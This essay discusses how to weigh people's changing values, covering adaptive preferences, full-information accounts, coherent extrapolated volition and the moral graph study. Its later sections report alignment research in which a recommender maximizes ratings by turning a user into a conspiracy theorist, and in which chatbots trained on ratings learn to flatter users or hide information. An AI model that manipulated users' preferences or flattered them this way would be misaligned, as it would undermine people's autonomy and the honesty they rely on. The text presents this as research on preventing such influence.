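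A council might count past years out of respect for experience, or future years because the young will live longest with the result. The first choice gives the older resident five times the younger one's influence, and the second does the reverse. Counting all adult years treats them equally, but five sixths of the younger one's weight then depends on predictions. Bostrom notes another advantage for the old: people usually care about their own future, so satisfying what someone wants at 70 also satisfies their younger selves' wish for a good later life. He warns against hastily concluding from this that money should be transferred from young adults to the middle-aged.

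The same rules determine whether the dead count. Rønnow-Rasmussen points out that if past desires have full weight, we might have to prefer a world where everything the dead wanted has happened but nothing is alive to one where living beings have what they want. Heathwood's rule gives the dead no weight, because they no longer want anything. Brandt adds that there are good reasons to carry out wills even if the dead gain nothing, since living people want to control what happens to their property.

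Bostrom argues for counting the desires of the dead by appealing to special relativity, which implies that observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which distant events have already happened. If only a person's most recent desire counted, someone in a fast enough spaceship could change their own obligations by changing speed. But observers agree on the order of events within one person's life, so a rule that counted only the last desire a person ever has would avoid this objection.

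People not yet born are harder to leave out if the values that count are those people hold when the emergency law restricts them. If the law stays in force for fifty years, it will restrict many people who do not exist yet. The council would have to guess what they will value, and growing up under the law may affect their values.

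## Which changes should count

People who grow up under an emergency law may come to approve of it just because they have got used to something they cannot change. Its supporters may still cite that approval as evidence that the law is good. A council that follows every change in people's values will count this resignation as support, but it cannot ignore every change without also ignoring what people have learned.

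### Getting used to things

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox has an *adaptive preference*. It stopped wanting the grapes because they were out of reach, and it neither chose nor noticed the change. Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from learning and from deliberate efforts to be content with what one has.

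One way to recognise learning is to ask whether the change would reverse. Suppose someone moves from a village to a city and comes to prefer city life. If they would prefer the village again as soon as they moved back, they probably just adapted to where they lived, but if they would still prefer the city, they probably learned something by living in both places.

This test can mislead, because the million people in the epidemic example also return to their old ranking when the outbreak ends, yet they have not adapted as the fox did. The outbreak changed how dangerous the options were, but being out of reach did not change how the grapes would taste.

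Health services face a similar problem when they measure the benefit of a treatment. Patients often rate their condition as less bad than members of the public do when they imagine having it. Some patients may have lowered their hopes, like the fox. Others may have found new activities they enjoy, or changed their standard for what counts as bad health. Members of the public may think only of what they would lose. The gap between the ratings does not show which explanation is right.

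Whether we use the public's ratings or patients' ratings can change which treatments look worthwhile. Suppose that on a scale from 0 (as bad as being dead) to 1 (full health), the public rates a condition 0.6 and patients rate it 0.8. Curing someone for ten years then adds the equivalent of 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4 years of full health by the public's rating, but only 2 by the patients'. Keeping a patient alive for ten more years without a cure adds 6 by the public's rating and 8 by the patients'.

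The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, uses patients' descriptions of their health from a standard questionnaire, but takes the value of each state of health from a sample of the general public. The usual argument is that the public pays for the service and anyone may need it. Using the public's values also keeps patients' adaptation to illness from making a cure look less worthwhile. The drawback is that many of the people who supply the values have never had the condition.

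### What people would value if they knew more

The public may not know what the illness is like, and long-term patients may have forgotten what good health was like. *Full-information accounts* of well-being therefore define what is good for a person as, roughly, what they would want for themselves if they knew all the facts about each of their options and could fully imagine what it would be like. Sobel (2009) defends this approach in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, and Henry Sidgwick, John Harsanyi and John Rawls also supported some form of it. One of Sobel's examples is a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but does not know that they are incompatible. Another is someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if they tried it.

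Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, rejects full-information theories but sees their appeal. If a person's good had nothing to do with what motivates them, it would be unclear why they should take an interest in it. But people can be wrong about what to want. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) makes a similar point about morality: if a person's disapproval of something were enough to make it wrong for them, they would have nothing to learn from reflection.

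In 1994, Sobel argued that it is hard to see how anyone could have all this knowledge at once. For example, someone who has had many first kisses can't experience another the way a person who has never kissed anyone would. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel adds that the limitations these accounts remove help shape what people can value.

The order of the experiences may matter too. Suppose a researcher could let a woman try a religious life and a secular one. If she tried the religious life first, the secular one might feel empty, and if she tried the secular life first, the religious one might feel confining. Either way she would know both lives, but she would want different things depending on which came first. Erasing her memory of the first life before she tried the second would remove this effect, but she would need to remember both to compare them.

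Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises two further objections, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. One is that people may not care what their informed selves want. For example, a woman without empathy freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self needs empathy to understand how this hurts them, and so may want her to stop. But that self's wishes may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self loves it.

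Rosati also objects that an informed self may be impossible. Such a self would have to be able to become either a sympathetic or an indifferent person to appreciate both lives from the inside. It might then have no character of its own from which to prefer one life.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a self is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. Norlin also points out that the objections apply only to accounts on which the informed self knows everything about its options. A more modest account could appeal to what someone would want if they knew as much as they can. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu responds to the related worry that full-information accounts tie people to their current motivations even if these conflict with their ideals. Beaulieu's solution is to count the ideals among the motivations.

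The modest account is more useful for estimating values, because a researcher can give people information but cannot give them a different character. But it would not settle every case. Blandine could learn as much as possible about playing in a band and studying physics and still not know whether her old or new values should count.

### Why correct people's desires at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch challenges those who think that desiring something makes it good for a person to explain why informed desires should count instead of actual ones. He compares correcting desires to putting a new battery in a watch, which makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and a new battery would improve nothing. Similarly, Enoch argues, correcting people's desires makes sense if some things are good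 for them whatever they desire, but then their desires are only evidence of what is good and do not make it good.

Sobel replies that the correction is meant to reveal a different fact, namely what the option would be like. Someone testing which ice cream a person likes best has them cleanse their palate between flavours so that they respond to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste they used earlier. The tester can do this without believing that one flavour is best regardless of what the person likes. Similarly, the woman who wants to marry her sweetheart really wants a marriage that she could not have with him. Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

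Sobel's reply justifies correcting mistakes about the options, which is much of what a public body needs to do. If Amber opposes closing the bars because she does not know how the disease spreads, researchers can tell her and ask again, without guessing what a wiser Amber would value. Sobel discusses Donald Hubin's view, which allows only this kind of correction. Researchers would take what people want for its own sake as given, and use information only to find out what would satisfy those wants. But this view would not help with someone who never had the chance of an education and has truly stopped wanting one.

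### Extrapolating the wishes of a population

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies the idea of informed wishes to everyone together and proposes this as an aim for a very powerful AI system. The system would work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be, and had grown up further together. It would act where these wishes converge and fit together.

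Acting only on shared wishes avoids some of the choices between aggregation rules, but not the difficulties with informed selves. If the order in which one person learns things can affect their wishes, the same is true of a population. People who "grew up together" might agree on different things depending on who influenced whom. And if their wishes did not converge, the proposal would help little with urgent decisions.

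Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that such a system would treat people as black boxes, observing their behaviour and simulating what they might want. Others would find it hard to check the result because they would have no informed population to compare it with, so they might not be able to tell a mistaken conclusion from a wise but surprising one.

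### Asking people which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues prefer that people do the reflecting themselves. They propose a *moral graph*, a network that records which values people consider wiser than others in a given context. They reject averages and majority votes on values because these discard what people learn as their values change.

They also use a narrower notion of value. For them, a value is a set of things that a person pays attention to in a certain kind of choice, and not merely as a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second consideration reflects a value. The researchers build the graph in four steps:

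1. Each participant chooses one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One is from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one is from a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, and one is about the weapons used in the January 6th riot in the United States.
2. The language model GPT-4 interviews the participant about what the reply should take into account and summarises their value on a card. If they start with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it asks about choices they have made in their own lives.
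3. GPT-4 writes stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and participants say whether that person became wiser. The new value is wiser if it makes the old one unnecessary, either by clarifying what was important about it or by balancing it with other concerns.
4. If most participants agree that the person became wiser, an arrow connects the old value to the new one.

The researchers then rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm originally used to rank web pages. PageRank also counts indirect support, so if people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, D gains from both judgements.

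They tried this with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97 per cent ended up with a card. The graph contained 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. Most participants (89.1 per cent) felt well represented. The researchers also showed people their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought their value's position was fair.

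Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the method finds expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was what the researchers call "informed autonomy". As more judgements came in, that value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question.

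The main weakness is that Klingefjord and colleagues instruct GPT-4 to write stories that make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants are judging a story written to persuade them. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story may sway people. To check this, they could have GPT-4 write an equally persuasive story about the opposite move. If participants approved of both, their answers would reflect the writing more than the values.

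### Discussion and second thoughts

Participants in the moral graph study read about other people's values but did not meet. In a *deliberative poll*, a method James Fishkin developed, organisers survey a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced briefing material, question experts and discuss the issue in small groups. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List, Fishkin and others found that people's rankings afterwards came closer to fitting a single arrangement of the options along a line, like the closing times in the earlier example. This makes voting cycles less likely, although people did not generally agree more about which option was best.

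People may change their minds in a discussion because they hear a good argument or because the person next to them sounds confident. Even a change that lasts may come from a bad argument, so the organisers would need to ask people for their reasons as well as their new answers.

A simpler procedure is to show people their own judgements together. The 2026 experiments in *Fallible but improvable* used pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. In the largest experiment, 1,313 people judged five pairs on a six-point scale. They gave the two cases different ratings in 62 per cent of the pairs. They then judged the cases again in one of three ways:

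| Second round | Inconsistent pairs whose ratings moved closer | Inconsistent pairs whose ratings became equal | Average fall in a person's total inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases on separate screens | 56% | 38% | 23% |
| Both cases on one screen | 68% | 52% | 38% |
| One screen, after assessing their own consistency | 66% | 51% | 48% |

Some of these pairs would have moved closer by chance, because a large gap caused by wavering in the first round would often be smaller in the second. But the three groups started about equally inconsistent, so chance does not easily explain why people improved more when they saw both cases together. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.069). People who recognised their inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, but some of them left it alone, and some other people reduced theirs without recognising it.

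Consistency alone does not show which judgement should count. Someone who rates two equivalent cases 2 and 5 can become consistent by settling on either number. People who see two similar cases side by side may also think their answers are supposed to match. Researchers could reduce these problems by asking people which of their original answers they stand by, and why.

Keswani and colleagues similarly suggest showing some of the people who changed their answers about kidney patients where they contradicted themselves. For others, the latest choices should count most if they were still working out their views, and the earlier ones if they were getting tired. If they were wavering, a method that allows for noise is enough.

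### When the estimator changes the values

A program that recommends videos estimates what people want and also chooses what they see next, which can change what they want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this by extending the Markov decision process so that the state includes everything that affects how a person rates the program's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rating of an action can therefore depend on which version of the person judges it.

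In one example, a program can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob rates the first theory at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at 100. If the program maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, showing him three theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Over three or more steps, showing him theories beats doing nothing, so the program makes him a conspiracy theorist.

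Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases in which one action permanently changes a person. If the change would let the program get higher ratings per step in the long run, a program that plans far enough ahead will make it, because the gains at every later step eventually outweigh the one-time loss. Planning over a shorter period does not remove the problem, because some kinds of influence bring immediate gains. Clickbait attracts people at once but makes them trust the recommendations less, and avoiding it was one reason YouTube explored planning further ahead.

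Carroll and colleagues compare eight aims that a program could have. Each can lead to undesirable influence or forbid too much:

| Aim | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Maximise the person's ratings at each moment | The program changes people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Maximise their ratings at the end | It may use any influence that they end up approving of |
| Maximise the ratings they would give at the start | It can stop people from changing their minds |
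| Use the values they would have had without the program | It can't help people improve on those values and may still influence them |
| Maximise ratings at each moment without affecting how values develop | Often it can only do nothing |
| Maximise only the next rating | It may still choose clickbait, and it becomes less capable |
| Maximise ratings by one set of values chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the values, and the program may lead people away from them |
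| Do at least as well as doing nothing by every set of values the person could come to hold | Often it can only do nothing |

A program that follows someone's starting values can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life if he tried it. The program encourages him to become a poet, and keeps encouraging him after he comes to hate it. Coherent extrapolated volition, which they place in the seventh row of their table, could fail in the same way.

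The last aim is their own proposal. It allows the program to influence people only if every version of the person would accept the result. Among the policies that meet this condition, it also rules out any that the program could improve according to one set of values without making it worse according to another. In Bob's case, the program can only do nothing, because Bob as he is now objects to the alternative. The proposal gives a veto to every version of a person that the program could create, including versions who would exist only if the program had manipulated them.

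Some of these aims roughly match what existing systems do. A program that maximises clicks follows people's reactions at each moment. When people rate a chatbot's reply after reading it, training can reward the chatbot for flattering them or hiding information, as in the second row.

The examples prove that each aim can fail, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. Suppose a patient rates painful exercises at −100 at first and at 100 after getting used to them. Many people would want a program to encourage this patient but not to convert Bob, and the numbers can't explain that difference.

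### Limiting how values change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and propose rules for how they may do so. A system would try to improve people's well-being under five constraints:

- It may cause only limited conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, longer-term commitments and values.
- Looking back at the end, the person should not strongly prefer that things had gone differently.
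- The person's preferences may not move too far or too fast from a baseline, such as how they would have developed with a human tutor.
- Factual errors that affect the person's preferences should not increase.
- The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Bob would satisfy the second constraint after becoming a conspiracy theorist, so protecting him depends on the third. But Kanwal and Tran's formula for the third constraint compares expected preferences, so it can miss influence. If a program is equally likely to raise someone's weight on safety from 0.5 to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1, the expected weight is still 0.5, and the formula registers no influence. Comparing the full distributions of possible preferences would fix this.

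Limiting how much preferences can change also treats recovering from an addiction the same as developing one. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that no intervention is a poor baseline if a person's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. They also accept that somebody still has to decide which changes are improvements.

The constraint on factual errors is easier to apply because it requires agreement only about the facts. A government consulting residents on an emergency law could follow it by publishing accurate infection figures, even if exaggerated ones would win more support. A limit on how far the government may move public opinion is harder to apply, because the government would both benefit from the shift and choose the baseline for measuring it. An independent body could choose the baseline instead, but it would have to side with one of the two ministers and decide whether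 fear in an epidemic helps people see what matters or distorts their judgement.
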